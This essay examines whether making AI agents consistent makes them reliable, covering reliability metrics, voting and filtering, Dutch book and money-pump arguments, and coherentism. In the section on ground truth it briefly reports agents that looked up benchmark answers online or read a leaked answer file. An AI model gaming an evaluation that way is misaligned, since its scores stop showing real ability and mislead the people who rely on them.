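# Coherence-seeking architectures for AI agents and whether consistency pressure makes them more reliable

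## What consistency pressure is and how to tell whether it helps

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It reads a request, searches or calls other software, takes in the results and acts again until it finishes. Many of an agent's mistakes show up as inconsistencies. It may give two different answers to the same question, keep notes that cannot all be true, or take an action that is not in its plan. Some developers therefore build or train systems to keep their beliefs, plans, actions and answers consistent, hoping that this will also remove the errors. The term "coherence-seeking architecture" describes such systems in general and is not the name of a single established design.

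Consistency is agreement between things that ought to agree, such as repeated answers, or a plan and the action that follows it. Coherence is the formal version, in which beliefs, probabilities or preferences satisfy the rules of logic, probability or rational choice. A "belief" here is a statement that a system stores or gives as true. Consistency pressure is any mechanism that selects or rewards a system's outputs for agreeing with one another, or repairs them so that they agree. Reliability is how dependably a system does its task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions. A run is one complete attempt, with all its steps. How often consistency pressure produces reliability is an open question.

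### What can disagree in one task

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon, with flights and three hotel nights, for no more than €800. If asked twice for the cheapest suitable flight, the agent may name a morning departure the first time and an evening departure the second. It may record that the hotel charges €150 a night, that the stay is three nights and that the hotel bill is €400, but these beliefs cannot all be true. It may note that the last airport train leaves at midnight and still plan to take one at 00:40. It may plan to buy a refundable fare and then buy a non-refundable one.

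An agent can also respond inconsistently when the same request is worded differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine a booking agent that handles "departing Friday morning" correctly but searches the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM". If the agent produces both an itinerary and calendar entries from the same request, the two may also show different return dates. Similarly, a program and its tests may not match even when both come from one specification.

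Not all of this variation is error. Two different flights may both suit the user, or the request may be unclear. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, lists ambiguous instructions as a cause of variation between runs, separate from randomness and changes of plan. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, also point to tools such as search engines, which do not behave identically each time. Forcing runs to agree in such cases may only hide the need to ask the user a question.

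### Selecting, repairing and training

Developers can also apply consistency pressure by selecting among the agent's outputs after it produces them. For example, the agent plans the Lisbon trip five times, and a majority vote takes the answer that most runs give. With an agreement filter, the system answers only when the runs agree, and otherwise abstains or asks for help. The filter's coverage is the share of tasks that the system still answers.

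Repair changes outputs to satisfy a constraint, which is a stated relation between them, such as "nightly rate times nights equals hotel bill". If the outputs are a rate of 150, 3 nights and a bill of 400, a program can detect the mismatch. But it could fix the mismatch by changing any of the three, and the constraint alone gives no reason to prefer one, so a repair can easily overwrite a correct number.

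Training changes the model itself. Developers reward the model for giving consistent answers, or they use its most common answer as a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although no outside source has confirmed it. The trained model may need only one run where voting needs five, but training can also reward it for consistently giving a wrong answer.

### Agreement without correctness

Consistency and correctness can come apart in both directions, as five runs of the Lisbon task illustrate.

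| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | All five runs book the same flight, and it fits the request | All five runs book the same flight, for the wrong Friday |
| **Inconsistent** | The runs book different flights, and each fits the request | Some runs book a flight that fits, and others book the wrong day |

Consistency pressure moves a system from the bottom row to the top row, but it does not itself determine the column. A wrong day in two runs out of five is a variable error, and comparing the runs will expose it. The wrong Friday in all five runs is a consistent error, a wrong answer that the system gives repeatedly. Someone who checked only whether the runs agreed could not tell an agent that makes this error from a perfect one.

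Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, depending on whether their failures are fixed or random. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40 has the same 60% accuracy as an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task. But the chance of success in all five of five runs, which researchers write as pass^5, is 60% for the fixed-failure agent and under 8% for the random-failure agent. On questions with one right and one wrong answer, a majority vote over five independent runs raises the random-failure agent's accuracy from 60% to about 68%. The fixed-failure agent stays at 60%, because its five runs repeat the same 40 mistakes. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each question falls to about 32%, because the majority is usually wrong.

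Real runs are less independent than that. Rabanser and colleagues separate transient errors, which a retry can correct, from persistent ones, which come from a blind spot. They also warn that voting across several language-model agents may help less than expected, because the agents often share training data and fail together.

### How Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think agents do not yet fit this definition. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers instead propose a working set of twelve metrics in four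 groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They drew these groups from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

The researchers measure consistency over repeated runs under identical conditions. For outcome consistency, they run each task K times, compute the share of successes p, and score the task as (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Swapping successes and failures doesn't change the score, so a task also scores 1 if the agent fails every time.

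Trajectory consistency measures how similar the actions are across runs, in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two frequency distributions. The second compares order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. If one run searches flights, searches hotels and books, and another searches hotels, searches flights and books, the pair scores a perfect 1 on frequency but only 0.33 on order. Resource consistency measures variation in cost, time and calls to other software. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and take the exponential of the negative average, so that no variation gives 1.

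Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions (failing tools, altered data formats, reworded requests) divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower is better. An agent that is 90% confident in an answer scores 0.01 on that question if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. An agent's Brier score improves when its average confidence matches its accuracy and when it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If 70% of answers are correct, 70% confidence in every answer gives a Brier score of 0.21. Confidence of 95% in the correct answers and 30% in the wrong ones gives about 0.03. Rabanser and colleagues report one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better on all their metrics.

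Their overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare but severe failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the same family of measures but rejects any composite score, and calls for setting minimum results before the runs begin.

The overall score deliberately leaves out accuracy too. In *New Paper*, an essay on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that accuracy concerns how often agents fail, while reliability concerns the nature of those failures. This definition is narrower than doing the task dependably and correctly, and it gives odd results for the least accurate agents. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that the model, released in March 2024, has 20.5% accuracy on airline customer-service tasks, with outcome consistency of 0.76 and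 overall reliability of 0.70. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and file handling, Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists the same outcome consistency, 0.84, for the least accurate of 15 agents (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%).

The formula behind those figures counts only successes, so it gives five different wrong answers the same score as one wrong answer repeated five times. Comparing the answers would expose the first case, so some of these failures may be easier to catch than the score suggests. The metric also depends on accuracy more than its designers intend. An agent with 12.9% accuracy cannot score below about 0.55 on outcome consistency, however its successes are distributed, because an agent that nearly always fails has little room to vary.

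### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each task five times, using the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Runs still differed, which they attributed to causes such as rounding in parallel computation and changing server load. Agents running at a higher temperature may well be less consistent than these figures suggest.

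Over those 26 months, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page shows that OpenAI's model reached 60.3% accuracy and 0.80 overall consistency on the airline tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released four months later, shows 79.5% and 0.84. With only 26 tasks, the 0.04 gain in consistency could be noise. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 reaches 62.8% accuracy, but its consistency is 0.61, lower than the 0.71 of the least accurate agent in the table.

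Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* puts outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, between 0.55 and 0.87. (An earlier, widely read range of 30% to 75% came from a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results.) With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed results, and a score of 0.55 means that between 47% and 70% did. So variable error, which consistency pressure could reduce, is common even at temperature zero.

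Results for the other components were mixed. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA the models got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

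The study covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and its authors concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective. The composite score also has little room to rise, because robustness to tool failures and format changes was already near its ceiling for most models. The individual results on consistency are better evidence than the overall trend line, and they support the modest claim that a more accurate model is not automatically more repeatable.

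### What would count as helping

A mechanism that enforces agreement will nearly always raise measured agreement, so a rise in consistency is no evidence that it works. The evidence has to come from higher accuracy on independent ground truth, meaning correct answers the mechanism had no part in producing. For example, a model that trains on its own pseudo-labels will match those labels more and more closely whether or not it is right.

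Ground truth needs checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents may also get hold of the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier evaluation project by some of the same researchers, describes agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. The Princeton team later found that its own GAIA set-up left the answers in a file that agents could reach, and it closed that route and two others before publishing its final results. An agent that copies from an answer key will be both consistent and correct, but its score won't show how well it would do on a real task.

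Xing and Lin note that redundant runs and frequent consistency checks consume computing power and energy, and suggest scaling them to the risk of the task. Filtering by agreement also means the agent answers fewer requests. Say an agent handles 100 booking requests and gets 60 right. With an agreement filter, it answers 50 and gets 45 right. Accuracy on the answered requests rises from 60% to 90%, but users receive 15 fewer correct bookings, and 50 requests go back to a person. That may be an excellent trade for non-refundable flights but a poor one for restaurant suggestions. The benefit also depends on the filter having a useful signal. When Rabanser and colleagues tried filtering τ-bench tasks by the agents' own stated confidence, most models did no better than random selection.

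A vote over five runs uses about five times the computation of a single run, so comparing the two overstates the benefit of voting. A fairer baseline uses the same amount of computation in another way, such as one longer attempt, or several attempts with each booking checked directly against the dates and the €800 limit.

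## What coherence arguments prove about the cost of inconsistency

Philosophers and economists developed coherence arguments long before anyone built an AI agent. These arguments show that someone whose probabilities break the rules of probability, or whose preferences run in a circle, is open to losses that a coherent person would avoid however the world turned out. The same reasoning applies to software that assigns probabilities or ranks options, so it offers a theoretical case for consistency pressure, though it proves less than some writers on AI have claimed.

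### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip assigns a probability of 0.6 to the fare rising before Friday, and also 0.6 to it not rising. The agent would consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the fare rises, because its expected payout is $0.60. It would consider the same price fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the fare doesn't rise. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1, because exactly one ticket wins. It loses $0.20 whether or not the fare rises. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

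An agent also loses money if its probabilities for A and not-A sum to less than 1. If it puts 0.4 on each, it will sell both tickets for a total of $0.80 and then owe the buyer $1. The conflict can also involve more than two beliefs. Suppose the agent puts 0.3 on the hotel confirming on Friday, 0.3 on Saturday, and only 0.5 on "Friday or Saturday". A bookmaker sells it the first two tickets for $0.60 and buys the third from it for $0.50. The agent must pay out on the third ticket whatever it wins on the first two, so it loses $0.10 in every outcome.

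The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book argument in passing in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti later developed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if a set of probabilities breaks any of the rules of probability, some set of bets at prices matching those probabilities guarantees a loss. The argument also needs the converse, that no finite set of such bets can guarantee a loss if the probabilities are coherent. Lehman and Kemeny proved this independently in 1955. Without that result, coherent agents might be just as exposed to guaranteed losses, and such losses would be no reason to become coherent.

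However, the agent may never suffer this loss, because it can refuse the bets or might never be offered them. The philosopher Alan Hájek also pointed out that incoherent prices allow guaranteed gains. A buyer who pays the agent $0.60 for each ticket gives it a $0.20 profit whatever happens. His fix is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent agents can then make guaranteed gains too, but only incoherent agents are exposed to guaranteed losses. The threat is most realistic when an agent must quote prices to someone trying to profit from them, as in arbitrage against AI forecasts.

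Some incoherence is also reasonable. In their stricter form, the rules require probability 1 for every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet worked out. An agent that hasn't finished checking a long calculation may sensibly give it a 0.5 probability of being correct, even though this breaks the rules. A bookmaker would have to finish checking the calculation before he could exploit the agent's incoherence.

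### Preferences that run in a circle

The equivalent argument for preferences is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in title outweighs $500. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in title.

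The candidate starts with contract A and accepts the dean's offer to replace it with C for a $20 bribe. The candidate then pays another $20 to replace C with B, and a third $20 to replace B with A. The candidate now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would accept the first offer again. A booking agent could rebook flights in the same kind of circle, paying a change fee each time, if it ranked them by comfort when prices were close and by price when prices were far apart.

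A candidate who knew all the offers in advance would see the trap. Suppose only the last trade costs money. The candidate knows that holding B will lead to paying for A, and prefers C to that, so takes C and stops. Gustafsson accepts that this objection defeats the standard version and builds another in which looking ahead doesn't help. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for a small fee, with no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C.

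The candidate reasons backward from the last offer, where they would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying a small fee for A and ending up with B. The candidate prefers A to B by more than the fee, so they pay for a contract that was available for free.

This reasoning assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still available, not on what the agent turned down earlier. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability and defends it against the reply that an agent can escape the pump by making a plan and sticking to it. Critics see the principle as the weak point, and *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection. Unlike the Dutch book theorem, which is a mathematical result about bets, a money pump argument also needs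 an assumption about how agents ought to choose.

### A guaranteed improvement in accuracy

A third argument is based on accuracy instead of money, so it may persuade someone who never gambles. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total squared error however the world turns out. De Finetti proved this for squared error, and the philosopher James Joyce made it the basis of a theory of rational belief in 1998. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a self-contained proof for a much wider class of error measures.

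Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.4 to not-A. If A is true, its total squared error is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.17. If A is false, the error is (0 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 1.17. The table compares this pair of probabilities with four coherent pairs.

| Probability of A | Probability of not-A | Total squared error if A is true | Total squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
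| 0.90 | 0.40 (incoherent) | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.805 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Moving to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the error by 0.045 in both cases, so the agent can make this change without knowing anything about fares. On a graph with the probability of A on one axis and the probability of not-A on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of the line are the two possible outcomes. The nearest point on the line to (0.9, 0.4) is (0.75, 0.25), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.9, 0.4) to either end is the squared distance to the line plus the squared distance from (0.75, 0.25) to that end. Moving to the line removes the first part, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, whichever outcome is true.

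Becoming coherent is not enough to improve accuracy. The pair 0.95 and 0.05 is coherent, but if A is false it scores 1.805, worse than the incoherent pair's 1.17. The theorem guarantees that *some* coherent set does better than the incoherent pair in every case, but many coherent sets do not. The theorem also does not settle whether beliefs that fit together are likely to be true.

Predd and colleagues' version covers every continuous proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that forecasters expect to minimize by reporting the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because announcing 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers that forecaster's expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Predd and colleagues also proved the other half of the result, that if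 a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every case.

One limit that matters for software agents is that the guarantee holds only if their beliefs don't affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a mind-reader who makes a statement true if the agent assigns it a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.1, and who otherwise arranges for the agent to be badly wrong. The total squared error for 0.8 and 0.1 is 0.05. Switching to the coherent pair 0.85 and 0.15 would reduce the error if the facts stayed the same, but the switch makes the statement false and raises the error to 1.445. The mind-reader is far-fetched, but an agent's published forecast can also affect the outcome by changing what people do.

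The other limit concerns beliefs that a system stores as true, without probabilities. Suppose each true belief earns one point and each false one loses two. Believing two contradictory statements then scores at most −1, and believing neither scores 0, so dropping both is always better than keeping both. But suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, and an agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. Those 100 beliefs cannot all be true, yet they score 97 whichever ticket wins, and no other selection from them does better in every case. Likewise, an agent with 1,000 stored statements, each 99% likely to be true, should expect about ten of them to be false. Deleting statements until no contradiction remains could remove more true beliefs than false ones.

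### Measuring how incoherent a system is

The geometry also gives a way to measure incoherence. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define it as the distance from a system's probabilities to the nearest coherent set:

incoherence(q) = the smallest value of L(p, q) over all coherent sets p

Here q is the list of probabilities the system gave, p is a possible replacement, and L adds up a penalty for the difference between the two on each statement. With squared differences, the pair (0.9, 0.4) has an incoherence of 0.045. The measure is zero for a coherent set and positive for any other. Under Hess and Levine's conditions, there is exactly one nearest coherent set.

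If L matches the scoring rule, moving to the nearest coherent set improves the system's score by at least the incoherence, and sometimes by more. Predd and colleagues consider two statements where the first implies the second, such as "the train arrives by midnight" and "the train arrives by 1 a.m.", with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. The first cannot be more likely than the second, and the nearest coherent pair gives both 0.75. Total squared error falls by 0.08 if the train arrives by midnight or after 1 a.m., and by 0.48 if it arrives in between.

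Comparing beliefs two at a time can miss incoherence. In Hess and Levine's weather example, a system assigns a probability of 0.8 to a warm day, 0.7 to a rainy day and 0.3 to a day that is both. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but all three together imply a probability of 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.2 that the day is warm or rainy. The nearest coherent set lowers the first two to about 0.73 and 0.63 and raises the third to about 0.37. Finding such conflicts takes more computation as the number of beliefs grows, because the coherent region has a corner for every possible combination of truth and falsehood, and thirty unrelated statements have over a billion combinations.

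A system that can't reach full coherence may still benefit from getting closer. De Bona and Staffel, in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022), show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. Moving from credences of (0.9, 0.4) in A and not-A to (0.8, 0.3) goes two-thirds of the way to the nearest coherent pair and cuts the squared error by 0.04 whether A is true or false. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, agrees that some such move exists but thinks Staffel's argument for the value of being less incoherent needs a small change. The direction of the move matters, because moving to (0.9, 0.2) also reduces the incoherence but raises the error from 1.17 to 1.45 if A is false.

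The nearest coherent set also depends on the measure of error. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative that penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, the nearest coherent pair to (0.9, 0.4) is about (0.79, 0.21) instead of (0.75, 0.25). If A is false, that repair has a squared error of about 1.24, which is worse than no repair. Philosophers have objected that if several error measures are legitimate and each leads to a different change, an agent might reasonably make no change. The objection can be met here because (0.75, 0.25) improves on the original pair under both measures, but the encyclopedia's discussion allows for cases where no repair improves on the original under every measure.

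### Whether capable agents will become coherent

Some AI safety researchers have drawn from these arguments the much stronger conclusion that any sufficiently capable AI system will end up maximizing expected utility. Such an agent behaves as if it gave every outcome a value, weighted each value by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that agents without this structure can be exploited. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so will waste a lot of money on taxis. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes a similar argument. If agents without this structure inevitably waste what they value, and capable agents don't, then capable agents must have it.

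In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that none of the theorems usually cited supports the first step. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they meet four conditions, but it doesn't address losses or exploitation. Dutch book theorems do involve losses, but they constrain only probabilities. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest, since it links avoiding inferior strategies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes two of the conditions at issue, transitivity and completeness.

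Transitivity means that an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley points out that an agent could do neither and have what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose the booking agent has no preference between a room near the conference and a room by the sea, both at €150. If it is indifferent, a €5 discount on either room will make it prefer that room, but if it has a gap, it may still have no preference, because the rooms are good in different ways that it cannot weigh against each other so precisely.

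An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money through a pair of trades, but its preferences don't require it to accept both. For example, it could swap the conference room at €150 for the sea room, then swap the sea room for the same conference room at €155, and end up €5 a night worse off. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the agent refuses the conference room at €155 because it gave up the same room at €150. It can follow the policy without ever acting against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward through them. The policy violates Decision-Tree Separability because it depends on past choices, but that hardly seems a defect for software that keeps a log of its decisions.

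Yudkowsky answered that an agent with no preference between the options would not object to a swap, so an exploiter could swap them in whichever direction was most profitable. Thornley's policy addresses this directly by making the agent object to the second swap. Other critics granted that the usual statement of the theorem should begin "if an agent has complete and transitive preferences", but thought leaving this out was harmless. Thornley disagrees, because much of the argument's purpose was to establish whether capable agents will have such preferences.

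A more serious reply is that the policy gradually removes the gaps in the agent's preferences. Every refusal restricts later choices, so after many decisions the agent acts much as if its preferences were complete. If chance determines which offers come next, the agent may have to settle its preferences in advance to avoid a bad sequence. Thornley responds that an agent with complete preferences can also end up, by chance, with something worse than it could have had, and the exchange ended without agreement.

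Another defence relies on the tasks agents do instead of the theorems. A long task takes many actions across different areas, and a system that keeps changing its goal will undo its own progress. Any process that completes such tasks must therefore be coherent over time, so developers who want agents to handle longer tasks are selecting for coherence, whether or not they realize it. The argument doesn't require the system to have anything like a self with its own preferences.

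This is the most useful reply for anyone designing agents, and it is somewhat persuasive, because an agent that books a flight, forgets why and cancels it will not finish arranging the Lisbon trip. But the conclusion applies to the whole process, not to each part. A model with muddled preferences can complete a long task if the software around it stores the plan and blocks actions that conflict with it. The conclusion also doesn't imply that a model will become more coherent by itself, since its training data and environment may shape it more than its existing goals do.

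AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists the conditions needed for the threat of loss to change an agent. The agent must be able to detect its incoherence, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, it must want to avoid them by becoming coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Developers with power over the agent can also supply these conditions from outside, as they do when they build in consistency pressure. Grace concludes that some pressure toward coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

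She also repeats AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because one can always invent a function that ranks that behaviour highest. We can therefore say that an agent wastes something only after deciding which resources matter, such as money or time. For a booking agent, the user's request determines which ones matter.

Thornley is right that no classic theorem proves that capable agents will maximize expected utility, and even some researchers who expect them to do so concede this. But his objection concerns preferences, so it doesn't affect the Dutch book theorem or the accuracy theorem, which concern probabilities.

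### Choosing which belief to change

A guaranteed loss gives a designer good reason to repair incoherent probabilities, at least where the repair costs less than the loss, but it doesn't show which probability is wrong. An agent that assigns 0.9 to A and 0.4 to not-A could lower the second number to 0.1, lower the first to 0.6, or change both, to 0.75 and 0.25. Only the last option lowers the squared error whether A is true or false. But because it changes both numbers, it is also the only option certain to alter a correct number if either of the originals was correct.

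The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object to the accuracy argument because a revision that guarantees lower error can conflict with the agent's evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. It puts 0.7 on heads and, incoherently, 0.6 on tails. Every coherent pair that guarantees a lower squared error puts heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, away from the known chance. The sensible revision is to keep heads at 0.7 and lower tails to 0.3. That pair does worse than the original if the coin lands tails, but its expected error, using the known chance, is 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the original pair and 0.465 for the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45.

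An automatic repair can use such knowledge if the designer weights each belief by the evidence behind it. Hess and Levine work out the case where each probability is a frequency from independent observations. Suppose the 0.9 for a fare rise comes from 90 past fares and the 0.4 for no rise comes from 10 others. Pooling them gives 81 + 6 = 87 rises in 100, so the repaired probabilities are 0.87 and 0.13, much closer to the better-supported 0.9 than an even split would be. The calculation depends on the observations being independent. If the 90 observations were instead 90 runs of one model that repeated the same error, the weighting would pull the repaired belief toward that error.

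## Whether beliefs that fit together are likely to be true

The accuracy theorem shows that an agent with incoherent probabilities could be more accurate, but it doesn't show that an agent whose beliefs fit together is right. Philosophers have long argued about whether beliefs that fit together are likely to be true. In that debate, coherence usually means mutual support, which takes more than obeying the rules of logic and probability. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2004) repeats an example from Laurence BonJour that compares two sets of beliefs. The first is that all ravens are black, that this bird is a raven and that this bird is black. The second is that this chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. Neither set contains a contradiction, but only the beliefs in the first set support one another.

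### Agreeing witnesses and coherentism

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each could have told many different false stories, so even if the story seemed unlikely at first, they are more likely to be telling the truth than to have hit on the same false story by chance. Lewis used the same reasoning to defend our reliance on memory, since separate memories can also support one another.

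In 1985, BonJour went further and defended coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together with other beliefs. Its main rival, foundationalism, holds that some beliefs need no support from others. Coherentism is attractive because every reason seems to need another reason behind it. Someone who believes a hotel is open because its website lists it as open needs a reason to trust the website, then a reason for that reason, and so on without end. BonJour replied that justification applies first to a whole system of beliefs, so there is no endless chain. On his account, a system is more coherent if many strong inferences link its beliefs and it leaves few anomalies unexplained.

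A well-plotted novel can be more coherent than real life, and many incompatible systems of belief could be equally coherent, though at most one of them is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most leading coherentists respond to these objections by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour's version relies on beliefs that a person acquires without inferring them. He treats these much like Lewis's independent witnesses, so his theory depends on what agreement between witnesses can establish.

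### How much a second witness adds

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two independent witnesses are each right 70% of the time. If the claim is true, both will say it is true with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it is false, both will say it is true with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When both say it is true, the probability that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. When five such witnesses all say it is true, the probability is about 0.99.

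| Two witnesses who agree | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent | 0.84 |
| Each right 70% of the time, one copies the other half the time | 0.75 |
| Each right 70% of the time, one always copies the other | 0.70 |
| Each right 50% of the time, independent | 0.50 |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent | 0.31 |

A witness who always copies another adds no evidence, and one who sometimes copies adds less than an independent witness would. If witnesses are right only half the time, their agreement doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true. If they are right 40% of the time, their agreement makes the claim less likely, because two such witnesses are more likely to agree on a falsehood than on the truth.

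That last result depends on there being only two possible answers. Suppose the witnesses are instead naming a train's platform, with eleven platforms equally likely. Each is right 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the ten wrong platforms. Both will be right 16% of the time, but they will name the same wrong platform only 3.6% of the time, so a pair that agrees is right with probability about 0.82. This is Lewis's coincidence argument, and it works only if mistakes are spread across different answers. If everyone who is wrong names the same platform, perhaps because an old timetable lists it, the probability falls back to 0.31, even though neither witness copied the other.

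### Whether agreement can create support from nothing

Lewis thought each witness must deserve at least a little trust beforehand. BonJour disagreed, claiming that close enough agreement between independent witnesses would establish their story even if none was credible alone. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extends an earlier proof by Michael Huemer and sides with Lewis. In the proof, independence means that once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one witness doesn't change what we expect another to say. A worthless witness is as likely to assert the claim when it is false as when it is true, so one such report doesn't change the odds that the claim is true, and neither does any number of independent ones.

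The result depends on that definition. Lewis required independence only on the assumption that the claim is false. Suppose two witnesses each say yes half the time whether or not the claim is true, but their answers always match when it is true and are unrelated when it is false. Neither answer alone is evidence for the claim, yet if both say yes, its probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. Their agreement supports the claim only because of an unusual link between the witnesses, which we would need to know about in advance.

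Huemer later decided that his proof had not refuted coherentism, because he came to doubt the proof's definitions of independence and of a worthless report. Under his replacement definitions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a report is worthless if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness doesn't back it up. Two such reports that agree can still support the claim. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism. Lewis's requirement is the sensible one for combining an agent's answers, since the standard definition fits most cases in which we would call sources independent.

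### Adding a belief that explains the others

In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a set of beliefs can become more coherent and less likely to be true at the same time. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him 200 miles away. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, and that the witness saw the twin. The new belief removes the conflict, but it could be false, so it lowers the probability that all the detective's beliefs are true.

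The encyclopedia gives a simpler example, in which "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until "Tweety is a penguin" is added. Suppose Tweety is picked at random from 1,000 zoo animals: 260 birds that fly, 30 penguins, 10 other flightless birds and 700 animals that are not birds and cannot fly. The first two statements are both true of 40 animals, and all three are true of 30. Adding the third statement therefore makes the set fit together better but lowers the probability that the whole set is true from 0.04 to 0.03.

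Whether adding the statement about the penguin raises coherence depends on how we measure it. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities, and his measure rises from about 0.18 to 4.5. Another measure is the probability that all the statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is. It falls from 0.04 to 0.03, and it can never rise when we add a statement to a set.

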